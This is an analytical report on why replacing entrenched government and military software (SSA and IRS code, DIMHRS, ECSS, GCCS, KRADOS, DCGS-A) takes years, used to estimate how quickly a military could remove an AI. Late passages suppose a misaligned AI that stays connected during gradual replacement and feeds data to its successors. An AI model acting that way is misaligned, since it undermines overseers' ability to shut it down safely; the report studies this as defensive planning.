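The Social Security Administration has more than 60 million lines of COBOL. The code issues Social Security numbers, manages payments and calculates how much each person should receive. A 2017 plan allowed five years to modernize the code, but the agency put it on hold during the pandemic, according to Fast Feed's *What could possibly go wrong?*, a summary of news coverage.

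In March 2025 Wired reported that DOGE intended to move the Social Security Administration's code to another language within months, according to SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly planning to rewrite Social Security Administration's software* (2025). Specialists objected to the schedule more than to the goal. Even small changes could cause failures across several benefit programs, according to *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months*, Reader Supported News' repost of the Wired article. In it, Dan Hon, a government technology consultant, warned that a rushed migration could leave people with the wrong benefits, long waits or no benefits.

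The schedule makes the objection easy to understand. Working through 60 million lines in six months would mean about 330,000 lines a day, weekends included. Software can translate code at that rate, but the agency's specialists could not have checked more than a small sample of the rules. Running the old and new programs in parallel for six months would also miss about half of the annual cycle, including any rule that applies only once a year during the months not covered. The agency could partly fill this gap by replaying old records through both programs, provided it had kept the old programs' results.

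The migration does not seem to have happened on that schedule. In its *FY27 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report*, current to February 2026, the Social Security Administration said it was modernizing its IT systems "over several years". It planned to build some of the changes auditors wanted into the new systems instead of the old ones, so the old ones were evidently still in use. It is not clear whether officials cancelled the 2025 plan or made it part of this longer program.

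### What AI changes

The IRS now expects AI to do much of this work. In March 2025 an IRS technology executive told reporters that generative AI could extract the logic from legacy code. Until then, the executive said, the agency had been moving away from its old languages mainly because few people could still use them (Nextgov/FCW, *IRS is evaluating its tech investments and modernization*, 2025). An AI that reads assembly well makes that shortage less serious. GAO describes several IRS tools meant to help staff understand and rewrite the old code, and according to the Treasury plan, AI-assisted tools helped improve the performance of some converted Java.

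Michael Faulkender, acting IRS commissioner for part of 2025, thinks this could finally let the IRS modernize. He joked that the agency had been five years away from modernizing for 35 years, and said the plan was to finish by 2028, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

The old program's output can be used to check the new program, which is a good technical reason for optimism. An AI can translate a routine, run both versions on millions of records, find the differences and try again, with little human help. Most software projects don't have nearly as complete a set of tests. AI can also write new test cases for rare situations, such as the pre-1983 retirees in the pension example, and draft the documentation that the original programmers never wrote.

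People closer to the work have been less enthusiastic. An IRS employee told Government Executive in 2026 that managers were "shoving AI at us" because they believed it could convert systems very quickly, but had not yet provided the right tools. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the agency as of June 2025 and called for action to address skills gaps.

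In December 2025, Moore and DelBene (2025) and nine other House members wrote to the acting IRS commissioner to ask who approved AI-converted code, what qualifications those people had, and how the agency would find errors that standard tests might miss. These are good questions, but some of the letter's evidence is weak. It cites research by METR, an organization that tests AI models, to argue that AI-written code is often wrong. METR chose a 50% success rate as the threshold for measuring how long a task an AI could complete, but the letter's footnote treats that figure as a finding about how reliable AI is. Models have also improved a great deal since that research in early 2025.

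Moore and DelBene also wrote that DOGE staff had said in May 2025 that the IRS was abandoning its code modernization and keeping the legacy systems. The Treasury plan includes code conversions in fiscal year 2025 and more to come, so either officials changed course or the staff described only part of the work. The plan is probably the better guide to what the IRS did, since it lists the programs that went into production.

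Neither the optimists nor the sceptics give figures for how much time AI saved on these systems or how many errors it introduced. But current models write and test software well enough that translation is probably no longer the slowest step. Deciding what the program should do is harder to speed up. An AI could find the $85 line in seconds and search the agency's archives for a settlement. If the file no longer existed, the AI could produce a convincing but wrong explanation. Someone with legal authority would still have to decide whether to keep paying.

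Bad data would remain a problem too. An AI can flag a taxpayer's record that has two birth dates, but someone may have to contact the taxpayer to learn which is right. The official who approves the new program also needs advice from people who understand the code. The agency still needs those people after the project ends, because code the AI wrote stays in the system even if the agency later removes the AI.

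The dates of the IRS project give a rough idea of how much time AI could save. The project began in April 2016, the team was charting its remaining defects by October 2022, and the engine went live in mid-2025. If AI had made the first six and a half years of work instant, finding and fixing mismatches would still have taken more than two and a half years at the IRS's pace. AI would presumably have shortened that stage too, but how much would depend on how many mismatches needed a person's decision.

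An agency in a hurry could also switch over with some mismatches unexplained and correct the wrong payments afterwards, but the people it had underpaid would have to manage without the money until then.

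## Replacing military pay, personnel and supply systems

The IRS owned the whole file it was converting, whereas the Pentagon has usually tried to replace dozens or hundreds of back-office systems, belonging to different organizations, with a single new one. In 2010 GAO reviewed nine of these programs, which the Pentagon expected to replace more than 500 legacy systems. Six were two to 12 years late, and five were $530 million to $2.4 billion over budget. The Pentagon abandoned two large programs of that period after spending about $1.8 billion. The Army finished a comparable program, and comparing it with those two may help show how much of the trouble came from the old software and how much from the people replacing it.

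### Why the systems are hard to merge

In the early 1990s, Army Reserve and National Guard troops who had served in the Gulf War received late or inaccurate pay and benefits. GAO traced errors like these partly to the fact that the military's many personnel and pay systems were not integrated. If a clerk records a Guard sergeant's call-up in a personnel system, but the pay system doesn't receive the change or receives it with the wrong date, the sergeant goes unpaid even though both programs are working correctly.

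A single shared system would close gaps like that one, but to build it, the services have to settle disagreements that separate systems let them avoid. Each service has its own rules for pay, assignments and promotion, and a common program has to include every variation unless someone persuades a service to give its version up. The old systems also pass data to one another, so a team that replaces one must keep the new system connected to the remaining old ones until they are replaced too. Many of these systems are small and local. The Army's new supply system alone was to replace thousands of local databases, according to U.S. Army (2017).

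The people giving up an old system also don't usually control the new one. If the new system fails, their soldiers go without pay or spare parts until another office fixes it, which is a sensible reason to keep the old one. The Defense Department began the Standard Procurement System in 1994 to manage contracts for the entire department, but GAO told Congress that eight years later some components had still not agreed to adopt it.

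Most of the newer programs used enterprise resource planning software, which is commercial software that keeps an organization's finances, stock and other records in one shared database. It is built around standard procedures, so a buyer whose procedures differ can change them to fit the software or pay to have the software modified. The military has often found both difficult.

### DIMHRS: one personnel system for every service

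In February 1998 the Department of Defense started the Defense Integrated Military Human Resources System, or DIMHRS, to combine pay and personnel records for all the services. It was meant to replace nearly 100 systems and track each person throughout their career, including moves between active duty and the reserves.

The schedule slipped almost immediately. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Acquisition Decision Memorandum for the Defense Integrated Military Human Resources System* (2010) describes a July 2001 document that projected a first working version by 2003. In August 2001, Defense paid $48 million for a license to PeopleSoft, a commercial personnel package, but it did not award the main development contract, worth $281 million over nine years, until September 2003. In 2005, GAO reviewed how Defense was defining requirements and managing the program, and warned that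 unresolved problems made delays and cost overruns more likely.

Later that year a new organization, the Business Transformation Agency, took over development, while the Pentagon's personnel office kept control of the requirements. The technical records seem to have become less detailed. In 2009 senior managers were asking for design documents as detailed as the ones the program had required in 2004, before the handover.

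Government testers began acceptance tests of DIMHRS in August 2008 but could not complete them. The Department of Defense's summary of the testing, *Defense Integrated Military Human Resources System (DIMHRS)*, attributes this to deficiencies in interfaces, data conversion and performance. An internal review that November found that oversight was ineffective and that there was no disciplined process for resolving issues, making decisions or communicating.

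The Defense Department spent about $800 million on development from 2003 and got a "common core" of 3,209 specifications and 39 interfaces, which officials said the contractor finished on September 30, 2009. The core was not a usable pay system, and the Pentagon's own draft analysis described it as "marginally connected" pieces that might not work together. The services also disagreed about what they would receive. The Army and Navy expected fully tested software, while the Air Force wanted everything written so far, finished or not. The Marine Corps said it didn't know enough about the core to decide how to use it.

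By then the Pentagon's acquisition chief had decided that the Army, Navy and Air Force would each develop a separate system and the Marine Corps would keep its existing one. The inspector general objected that this decision came before the cost analysis was complete. The estimated lifetime cost had risen from $1.7 billion to $16.1 billion. The larger figure included about $1.9 billion for keeping the old systems running, but without that money the new estimate was still about eight times the old one. Officials also argued that the two estimates covered different programs.

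The same draft estimated that a single shared system would cost $28.9 billion and be completed in fiscal year 2024 instead of 2017. The inspector general doubted these estimates because separate systems would need five data warehouses, while a shared system would need only one. The draft did not properly explain the difference, but it rejected the shared system because its requirements were so hard to define and control. The extra seven years may therefore have been largely time allowed for getting the services to agree.

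Defense Secretary Robert Gates told senators in 2010 that cancelling DIMHRS had not been controversial inside the department, and that the money had bought "an unpronounceable acronym". As many as 90 of the old systems were still in use, according to Stars and Stripes' *DIMHRS program dumped as a disaster*.

### ECSS: 200 logistics systems at once

The Air Force's Expeditionary Combat Support System, or ECSS, failed even though it did not need agreement from the other services. The Air Force planned to replace more than 200 logistics systems with a somewhat modified commercial package, the Dayton Daily News reported. The Air Force cancelled it in November 2012 after spending about $1 billion. One senior manager described the resulting capability as "negligible", according to SupplyChainBrain's *Report Details Costly, Failed Air Force Logistics Project* (2013). The Air Force had estimated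 that another $1.1 billion would deliver only about a quarter of the original plan, and not until 2020.

In a July 2014 report, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed resistance to change within the Air Force and a failure to redesign its procedures to suit the new software. It also blamed weak leadership, which is plausible given that the program had six managers in eight years. Senator John McCain, the subcommittee's ranking member, called the Air Force's management a "debacle".

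An Air Force review team was more positive, concluding that much of the work was reusable and calling ECSS "the first step to truly understanding the enormous task" ahead. That was a generous description of a canceled billion-dollar program, but it also suggests that after eight years the Air Force was only beginning to learn how its own logistics systems fitted together. Some of the people who had been learning this then left, as the cancellation eliminated 115 jobs at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio and about 500 contractor jobs nearby.

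### GCSS-Army: one old system at a time

The Army completed a similar project, the Global Combat Support System-Army (GCSS-Army), which tracks supplies, property and vehicle repairs. It seems to have done better than ECSS because the Army tried to replace less at once and spent longer testing the software with real units. Both projects used a commercial package and were run by a single service, so those features can't explain the difference.

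Program staff tested the system with an armored cavalry regiment in California in 2007 and 2010, then with a brigade in Texas in 2011. *GCSS-Army* (McDonough, 2016), an account by a member of the program office, reports that units had trouble adopting the whole system at once. The program manager therefore split the rollout into two waves.

Wave 1, from February 2013 to November 2015, replaced the Army's retail supply system and two related financial systems at 281 supply sites, for about 14,000 users. The U.S. Army's *The impact of enterprise resource planning systems on Army sustainment* explains that the new software continued to exchange data with the remaining legacy systems, so the Army could replace one old system at every site before starting on the next. Completing the wave let the Army retire a supply system it had used for more than 25 years, according to the U.S. Army's *GCSS-Army*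 (2015). If the Army had instead replaced a small part of every system at a time, it would have had to keep all of them running until the end.

Wave 2 covered property and maintenance records and about 140,000 users. Full deployment began in August 2015. The Army planned to finish by December 2017, and its contractor, Northrop Grumman, announced completion in March 2018 (Iriarte, 2018, *Northrop Grumman completes fielding of automated logistics system for the Army*). By then the program had converted records for 3.2 billion assets and connected the new system to more than 40 others.

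Most of the effort came before each unit's cutover. In Wave 1, preparation began 180 days ahead, with calls and site visits to check progress. Users took online courses and corrected errors in the old records. In the last 30 days, a visiting team trained everyone, moved the data, checked that all of it had arrived and switched the unit over. The unit lost access to its system during the move, a planned outage that the Army called a blackout. Two team members stayed for several weeks afterwards to help. Wave 2 units started preparing 240 days ahead because they had two blackouts, one for each old system.

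These accounts come from the Army and its contractor, and they contain very little about cost or users' complaints. The Army also reduced the job by postponing aviation maintenance and prepositioned stocks. Still, it replaced the systems it set out to replace, unlike the teams behind ECSS and DIMHRS.

### MOCAS: the system that outlived its successors

The Department of Defense pays many of its largest contracts through Mechanization of Contract Administration Services (MOCAS), which has outlasted several plans to replace it. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which uses MOCAS to administer contracts, celebrated the system's 50th anniversary in 2008. That implies a 1958 start, but MOCAS may be several years younger. Guinasso (2008), in *50 Years of the Best "Interim" Solution*, lists its original computers as an IBM 1440 and an IBM 360, which IBM announced in 1962 and 1964. Staats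 (1977), in the GAO report *Improved Management Needed for Automated Information-Handling Activities of Contract Administration*, also dates the wider effort to automate contract administration to 1964.

| Plan | Intended result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| MOCAS II, begun in 1967 | A new system by July 1970 | Ended in 1973 |
| Standard Procurement System, begun in 1994 | One system for all contract management | Only partly adopted; the Army has since retired it |
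| Defense Procurement Payment System, under way by 1998 | One system for paying vendors | Ended in December 2002 |
| Scheduled closure | No more MOCAS after 2002 | MOCAS stayed in use |
| Modernization contract, 2016 | Up to $142 million of upgrades to MOCAS and related systems | MOCAS still paid out $225 billion in fiscal year 2025 |

MOCAS II failed partly because its planners changed the design to meet an earlier date. In May 1967 the Defense Supply Agency approved a system that would let offices look up and update contract data directly. Four months later it chose a slower design that searched magnetic tapes record by record. Officials expected this to save a year, and they doubted that their existing equipment could support direct access. But the agency had called for the faster system in its own analysis. It abandoned MOCAS II after six years and about $15 million in design costs.

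The Standard Procurement System was meant to replace about 76 older systems, but it had fully replaced only two when Nextgov published *Defense halts procurement system* (2002). In October 2002 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the payment system planned alongside it lacked proper access controls and an adequate plan in case the systems feeding it failed, according to Government Executive's *Defense procurement system prone to security lapses* (2002). GAO reported that the department's comptroller ended the payment project two months later, citing poor performance and rising costs, when it was four years behind schedule and had cost over $126 million.

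MOCAS survived even though it did not work especially well. GAO found that in fiscal year 2002, adjustments to earlier entries made up about a quarter of the value of its contract payment transactions ($49 billion of $198 billion). But after the replacements failed, improvements to MOCAS made another attempt less appealing. According to Guinasso, the share of transactions handled electronically rose from under 10% to more than 93% in a decade, and annual maintenance costs fell from more than $20 million to $3.5 million.

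DCMA then stopped treating MOCAS as temporary. It predicted another 20 to 30 years of service and advised that future contract-writing systems would have to exchange data with it. The advice was practical, but each system that followed it added another dependency on MOCAS. By 2016 MOCAS had 50 interfaces and managed about 334,000 contracts worth $1.2 trillion, according to Defense One's *DOD names 7 to $142M deal for modernizing contract system* (2016). In August 2025 the Defense Finance and Accounting Service, the Pentagon's paymaster, introduced an arrangement in which MOCAS approves payments and the Navy's finance system sends the money.

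Removing even a small part of MOCAS can require changes to contract clauses that depend on it. When DFAS closed one of its three payment offices at the end of 2025, staff first had to modify contracts that named the office and assign them to one of the other two. DFAS warned contractors to check their contracts, because the invoicing system would stop accepting that office's code after December 31.

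The Army planned to shut down the Standard Procurement System the same month, according to the U.S. Army, and has since moved to a newer contracting platform. MOCAS, which the system was meant to replace and which is about 30 years older, was still in use. *Commercial Pay*, a federal page on payment accuracy, projects that MOCAS will pay out about $245 billion in the year after its fiscal 2024 estimate, so the amount passing through it is not shrinking.

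### Cancellations in 2025

The Defense Department is still trying to replace its personnel software. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled a system for managing the department's civilian employees. The project began in 2018 with a one-year schedule and a $36 million budget, and went $280 million over budget, according to Slashdot's *Pentagon Axes HR System After 780% Budget Overrun*, which summarizes a report in The Register. Officials had 60 days to produce a new plan, and the old civilian systems presumably had to stay in use in the meantime.

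In August 2025 Reuters reported that the Air Force and Navy were preparing to abandon nearly finished military personnel systems that had together cost more than $800 million, because officials wanted other companies to be able to compete for the work. DIMHRS had failed to give the services a shared system, and if the report is right, their attempts to build separate ones were at risk for reasons that had little to do with whether the software worked.

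GAO's annual assessment in June 2025 found less severe problems in the other programs. Of the 24 major defense business programs it covered, 14 had reported cost or schedule changes since January 2023. Twelve had become more expensive, and seven were delayed by a median of 15 months. Those delays look short next to the ones GAO found in 2010, but they built up over roughly two years, while the earlier ones built up over the whole life of each program.

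### Entangled software or bad management

Investigators mostly blamed management for these failures. They had plenty of evidence, but they were also looking for management problems, since an auditor can recommend clearer authority or a better cost estimate but can't change how many interfaces an agency had 20 years ago. Any program that runs out of money also looks badly managed in hindsight.

Technical problems with interfaces, data conversion and performance also kept DIMHRS from passing its acceptance tests. The first two are to be expected when a single program has to replace nearly 100. Better managers might have discovered these problems before 2008, when changing course would have been cheaper, but they would still have had to convert the data.

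The two causes are also hard to separate. The services argued over requirements partly because their existing rules differed, and those rules were built into the old software. Someone with enough authority could have ordered all of them to use one set of rules, but programmers would then have had to find every routine that relied on the old ones, and any rule set by statute would have needed a change in the law.

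GCSS-Army is probably the best guide to how long the technical work takes when management is reasonably good. The rollout lasted about five years, and the first field trial came six years before that. Some of that time was due to caution, since the Army rolled the system out in waves to avoid disrupting its supply chain. It could also have hired more teams. Fielding also got much faster. Wave 2 took about two and a half years, slightly less than Wave 1, but reached ten times as many users with fewer than twice as many fielding teams. More video calls and fewer site visits helped, and the teams had presumably learned from the first wave.

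The Air Force succeeded more quickly with a narrower task. It retired a 50-year-old payment system by moving its functions into another system, which cut hosting costs by about $1.2 million a year, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Modernizing the Air Force's wallet*. This did not require a common set of rules for the whole military. Removing a system by returning each job to the office that used to do it, or by moving that job to an existing system, would avoid many of the problems that caused DIMHRS to fail.

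A military removing an AI could therefore expect to escape some of these delays. It would not need to merge 200 systems, and a direct order from the top would settle arguments that the services dragged out for years. That advantage would be smaller if several services shared the AI and each had built its own procedures around it, because an order to stop using it would not settle which replacement they should accept. Either way, the AI's interfaces would need new connections, its records would need checking before anyone else relied on them, and its users would need training. The Army allowed each unit six to eight months for this work, even though it had already tested the replacement in the field.

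## Changing command and intelligence software while it is in use

Each Army unit that moved to the new supply system lost access to its records for a planned period and caught up afterwards. A headquarters that is directing aircraft or watching for missile launches can't pause like that. Its old software has to keep running until the new software takes over, and allies, other services and several classified networks may depend on both. The Pentagon managed a change like this in 1996, when it replaced its worldwide command network after an earlier attempt had failed. It has had much more trouble with the software that plans air campaigns. It began replacing that software in 2007, and the old version was still in use in February 2026.

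### Why command systems are harder to replace

An air operations center is the headquarters that runs an air campaign. Its main product is the air tasking order, a daily schedule of where each aircraft goes, what it does and when it refuels. While crews fly one day's order, planners are usually preparing the next two. A center at war therefore has no break in which to switch systems, unlike a payroll office, which can switch just after a payday.

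The software also has to work at several levels of secrecy. The networks an air operations center may use include a secret one, a top-secret one and separate ones for allies, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. Each network may need its own copy of a new system and its own authority to operate. The interfaces between networks need particular care, because they may have to pass on a target's location without revealing the spy or satellite that found it.

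Software used by allies and in weapons is updated on separate schedules. If the Air Force's new planning software sent out the tasking order in a better format, a destroyer or an allied squadron could not read it until its own software was updated, and the destroyer might have to wait until it was back in port. The Air Force would have to keep producing the old format until every recipient was ready. Changes also need outside approval. As GAO explained in 1998, a single test command certifies that command systems can exchange information before the services use them jointly.

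### WWMCCS and its failed modernization

The Pentagon created the World Wide Military Command and Control System, or WWMCCS, in the early 1960s to carry warnings to national leaders and orders to their forces. It began as a loose collection of systems each service had bought. *Worldwide Military Command and Control System*, a short history from the Federation of American Scientists, reports nearly 160 computer systems at 81 locations. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and Egypt, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent five urgent messages telling the USS Liberty, a surveillance ship, to move away from the coast. None arrived for more than 13 hours. By then Israeli forces had attacked the ship, apparently by mistake, and killed 34 Americans.

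After failures like this one, the Pentagon put the same model of Honeywell mainframe in 27 command centers. That made it easier to share information but tied the network to one supplier. Honeywell owned the operating software, which limited what the Pentagon could change. In early 1982 the company announced it would phase out support for that software by January 1986 (Pearson, *The World Wide Military Command and Control System*, 2000). In July 1982 the Secretary of Defense approved a replacement, the WWMCCS Information System (WIS).

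The plan for WIS avoided some obvious mistakes. Engineers meant to introduce it gradually so command centers could keep working. They would choose the software before the hardware to avoid depending on one manufacturer again. The contractor would rewrite the old COBOL programs in Ada, a language the Pentagon had commissioned to run on many kinds of computer. By December 1986 the Pentagon expected the whole program to cost about $2.3 billion.

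While Defense planned WIS, it was also paying for upgrades to keep its old computers running, and these removed most of the reason to buy new ones. Defense had identified seven deficiencies in the old computers. GAO's *Command and Control* (1988) found that the upgrades, at a total cost of about $155 million, had fixed or would soon fix six of them. The seventh was that nobody without a top-secret clearance could use a computer while it was processing top-secret information, and no computer then on the market would have changed that. Defense had also not written the security policy that a new system would have to satisfy, or defined the new planning functions that might have justified the purchase. GAO advised Defense to postpone spending $500 million on new computers, and Defense agreed.

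Pearson puts much of the blame for WWMCCS's problems on how the military was organized. The services had built systems for their own needs, and a better shared network would mainly have helped the regional commanders and made central control easier. In 1981 GAO described central management of the network's computers as "necessary but unattainable" and said that dozens of large studies had produced no meaningful progress.

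The Pentagon terminated WIS in 1992. By then the old network had supported the deployment of forces to the Gulf War, without a fault, according to FAS. GAO had predicted in 1988 that the upgraded machines would meet all defined requirements until at least 1996, the year the Pentagon replaced them.

### The 1996 switch to GCCS

The second attempt, the Global Command and Control System (GCCS), got its own program office in 1993 and replaced WWMCCS three years later. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks, led the work. *Global C2 Replacing Dated System* (Heitman, 1996) quotes an Air Force manager who said the new system would first match what WWMCCS already did, using mostly commercial products, and improve on it later. Engineers gave early versions to operators, who were quick to complain, and then reworked the software. In CHIPS's *GCCS-J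 Reflects on 20 Years of Service* (2016), an early member of the program office recalled that some changes took only months.

Route Fifty's *Defense makes critical system switch to GCCS* (1996) reports that regional commanders demanded extraordinary reassurance before giving up WWMCCS, and that many of its 5,000 operators were also skeptical. A senior DISA official said the turning point was the peacekeeping operation in Bosnia, where staff used both systems side by side. Commanders could watch GCCS work in a real operation and see how quickly DISA fixed its faults.

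Testing in July 1996 uncovered a more worrying fault. The two ways to search the GCCS database could return different answers because they treated blank fields differently. A commander who asked which forces were available could have received the wrong number without any error message. DISA missed its end-of-July deadline while it worked on a fix, according to Nextgov's *GCCS misses July deadline* (1996). GCCS had originally been due the previous summer. The head of the Alaskan Command chose not to wait and turned off WWMCCS in July 1996.

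In August, DISA ran another test in which staff moved real operations plans from the old system to the new one. *Joint Staff Upgrades Global Command and Control* (Roberts, 1996) reports that the Pentagon made the change official on August 30. DISA kept 20 of the old mainframes running as a fallback, but nobody was updating their planning databases any more. An official told Route Fifty that if GCCS failed catastrophically, DISA could transfer the plans back and be working again within 24 hours. A 24-hour outage would have been long during an attack, and the transfer would have worked only if staff could still get a recent copy of the plans from GCCS or a backup. WWMCCS had cost about $84 million a year to maintain, so DISA had a good reason not to keep the fallback forever.

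| | WIS (1982–1992) | GCCS (1993–1996) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | New planning functions, many of them undefined | Match WWMCCS, then improve |
| Software | Rewrite old programs in Ada | Mostly commercial products, plus planning programs from WWMCCS |
| Hardware estimate | $500 million for 35 sites | $25 million for 383 commands |
| Secrecy | Let users with secret and top-secret clearances share computers | Separate secret and top-secret versions |
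| Result | Pentagon terminated it | Replaced WWMCCS |

GCCS seems to have succeeded partly because it avoided the problems that had stalled WIS. Two separate versions were less convenient than one shared system, but they did not require a secure computer that nobody yet sold. The top-secret version ran on ordinary PCs and cost about $4 million. It arrived later than the other version, and DISA did not disconnect the last part of WWMCCS until June 30, 1997, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

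Timing helped as well. A decade of falling computer prices probably explains more of the difference in hardware costs than better management does. Pearson also points to a 1986 law that had centralized authority in the Defense Department. WIS was also supposed to arrive in phases, so gradual introduction alone doesn't explain GCCS's advantage. But the first phase of GCCS had a target that everyone could check, because WWMCCS was still running.

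DISA also left some of the hardest work for later. Military planners used a set of programs called the Joint Operation Planning and Execution System, or JOPES, to decide which forces to send and in what order. In 1996 DISA moved these programs from WWMCCS to GCCS, and the Joint Staff chose not to improve them until it had worked out what it wanted from a successor. JOPES kept its data on 16 servers around the world, and the data on them did not always match.

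DISA began developing the successor in 1998 and planned to introduce it in May 2000. By October 2002 the planned date had slipped by 46 months and DISA had spent about $28.4 million, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Global Command and Control System Joint Operation Planning and Execution System* (2003). One test had found 279 problems. The 1996 cutover was a success, but the time the Pentagon took to replace everything in WWMCCS also includes these years. GCCS is now an old system itself, and DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still includes it among current programs.

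### The software that plans air campaigns

Air operations centers have long used the Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS) to produce the air tasking order. According to Shephard Media, a typical center has about 80 systems, and TBMCS acts as their engine. It covers almost everything the Air Force and Navy fly, including cruise missiles, and the Marine Corps has its own version. Keeping it current has been expensive, and Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Receives Contract To Upgrade Air Ops System for Joint Theater* puts one five-year contract at $249 million.

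TBMCS is part of Increment 10.1, a package of 43 applications that various Air Force, Army and joint offices maintain. In 2007 the Air Force decided to replace the package with Increment 10.2, because the applications were becoming harder to fit together and harder to secure. Full development started in 2013 at an estimated cost of $375 million. By September 2016 the estimate had risen to $745 million and the schedule had slipped by three years, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *A Critical Change to the Air Operations Center–Weapon System Increment 10.2 Program* (2017).

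The inspector general found that the Air Force had underestimated the job. Increment 10.2 was supposed to combine 48 applications into one system, but the program office did not maintain those applications and could not change them directly. When an application's owner changed it, the 10.2 team had to adapt. The contractor made matters worse by starting with only nine people and assembling the software by hand, which was slow and introduced errors. It failed to comply with two formal government warnings to fix its performance.

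In November 2016 the Air Force told Congress that there was no suitable alternative to 10.2, and that upgrading the old system, 10.1, would cost more and take longer. Law360's *Air Force Cancels Air Ops Upgrades Amid Spiraling Costs* reported that the Air Force later cancelled Northrop Grumman's contract, and DOT&E dates the end of the whole program to 2018. The Air Force went on upgrading 10.1 anyway. DOT&E judged a new release of 10.1 effective at running air operations, although testers also found serious cybersecurity weaknesses.

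The Air Force gave the job of replacing 10.1 to Kessel Run, an in-house software unit that had been maintaining TBMCS since 2017. Kessel Run would build a set of smaller applications and release each when it was ready, rather than deliver one finished system. The main set is called the Kessel Run All Domain Operations Suite, or KRADOS. In April 2021, Kessel Run announced that KRADOS had reached a basic usable version (Kessel Run, 2021).

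On November 20, 2022, the air operations center in Qatar switched from TBMCS to KRADOS. According to Kessel Run's *AFCENT’s 609th CAOC shifts to user-focused software suite*, this was the first time the center had produced an air tasking order, and aircrews had flown it, without the old program. Kessel Run built KRADOS, so its praise for the software deserves some caution, but replacing TBMCS at a center that ran daily operations over the Middle East was a serious test. Kessel Run's leader said the work was "not even close" to finished, and the unit planned to move on to the center in Hawaii.

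Increment 10.1 was still in use at the Air Force's 21 air operations centers in February 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center*. The Air Force was still rolling out its replacement, KRADOS. A $374 million contract to maintain and modernize the centers runs until summer 2027, and Kessel Run has started planning a next-generation system, with a contract due in June 2027. The Air Force may therefore begin the next replacement before it finishes this one.

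### One function at a time or all at once

Kessel Run's approach replaces the old system gradually, with new modules taking over one function at a time while the old system does everything else. For refueling, for example, programmers could first build a module that reads the day's missions from the old system and works out which tanker aircraft should meet which fighters. For a few weeks, planners would compare the module's schedule with their usual one. Then they would start using the module's schedule and send it back to the old system, which would put it into the tasking order. Once nothing else used the old refueling function, programmers could remove it and move on to another.

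If the module failed, planners would lose help with refueling but could still issue the rest of the order. They would also be using the old system every day for other work, so it would be a better fallback than mainframes that nobody had updated since the cutover.

The difficulty comes from running the old system and the new modules at the same time. If a planner moves a bombing mission back an hour in the old system, the new module has to receive the change at once or it will send the tanker at the wrong time. Programmers must build an interface to pass these changes along and throw it away later. Someone also has to maintain the old system throughout, as Kessel Run did with TBMCS. The military can't switch the old system off until the new modules have taken over every function it still needs.

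The Space Force has that problem with SPADOC, a 1980s system for tracking objects in orbit. A three-stage program to replace it began in 2009. By 2018 the Air Force had fielded one stage, and it cancelled the program, which was three years late and $139 million over budget. The Space Force accepted a newer system, ATLAS, for initial operations in September 2025. In March 2026, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported that the version it tested lacked the minimum functions needed to retire SPADOC, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Key Space Force C2 Upgrade Still Faces Issues*. An official said the Space Force still planned to retire SPADOC in 2026.

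Gradual replacement can also outpace independent testing. The Air Force's last formal test plan for the air operations centers dated from 2011, and by 2019 the Air Force had not updated it to fit Kessel Run's way of working. DOT&E's later assessment, *Air Operations Center*, found that there was still no approved test strategy. Each small release may be safer than a single huge one, but somebody still has to check that the modules work together, as the failure at the spy-satellite ground station on New Year's Eve 1999 showed.

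A single cutover avoids a long overlap between the old and new systems, and it suits data that must have one official version. Two headquarters working from different deployment plans could send the same battalion to two places, so at some point everyone has to start using the new database. DISA combined an overlap with a cutover when it replaced WWMCCS with GCCS. Operators tried GCCS alongside WWMCCS for months, then DISA moved the official plans across in one short period.

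How a military should remove an AI from a command network would depend heavily on why it was removing it. If the military was in a dispute with the supplier but still trusted the software, it could replace one function at a time for as long as the contract allowed. If it suspected that the AI was misaligned, gradual replacement would leave the AI connected for months, perhaps supplying data to the modules meant to replace it. The military would then have a strong reason to accept a capability gap, at least in the functions where the AI could do the most damage.

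### DCGS-A and the product that soldiers wanted

The Air Force and DISA had to persuade users to accept a new system, whereas some Army users wanted a different product from the main intelligence system the Army was building. That system, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), collects reports, images and intercepted signals so that analysts can search them together. Some units in Afghanistan found it slow and difficult to use, and asked for software from Palantir, a commercial data-analysis company. In July 2010 the senior US intelligence officer there sent the Pentagon an urgent request for a better analysis tool. Two years later, Pentagon testers judged DCGS-A not operationally effective.

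Army officials resisted, arguing that Palantir's product did only part of what DCGS-A did and that relying on one company's software could make it harder to share data with other systems. The first point matters a great deal when planning a replacement. An analyst who uses a system mainly to map links between insurgents may reasonably prefer a product that does this well, without seeing the dozens of other connections the old system maintains. But the old system's other functions were little help to an analyst who couldn't get the main one to work.

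When the Army prepared to buy the next version of DCGS-A, it planned to pay for custom development. Palantir protested to GAO, then sued after GAO rejected the protest. In October 2016 a federal judge ruled that the Army had broken a 1994 law by failing to determine properly whether a commercial product could meet its needs, but the ruling did not require the Army to choose Palantir. In 2018 the Army picked Palantir and Raytheon to compete for work worth up to $876 million, and in March 2019, nearly nine years after the request from Afghanistan, it chose Palantir. Palantir has since become a major supplier of military software, including the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find and select targets.

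Much of that delay came from a dispute over how the Army should buy software, so it is a poor measure of how long the technical work takes. But the delay does suggest that soldiers' preferences can strongly affect a removal. A military that replaced an AI its analysts liked with something slower should expect requests for exceptions from the first week. Some would come from units in combat and would be hard to refuse.

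### Renewing a part and keeping the system

Sometimes the military gives up on a replacement, or never attempts one, and improves the old system instead. The Pentagon cancelled new ground-control software for its GPS satellites after years of delay, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Cancels $6B GPS Ground System Contract*. Without the new software, the Space Force had never been able to use all the features of its newest satellites. But engineers had added some of the missing functions to the existing control system, including support for encrypted military signals, and the Space Force said a decade of such upgrades had made it confident that it could make more.

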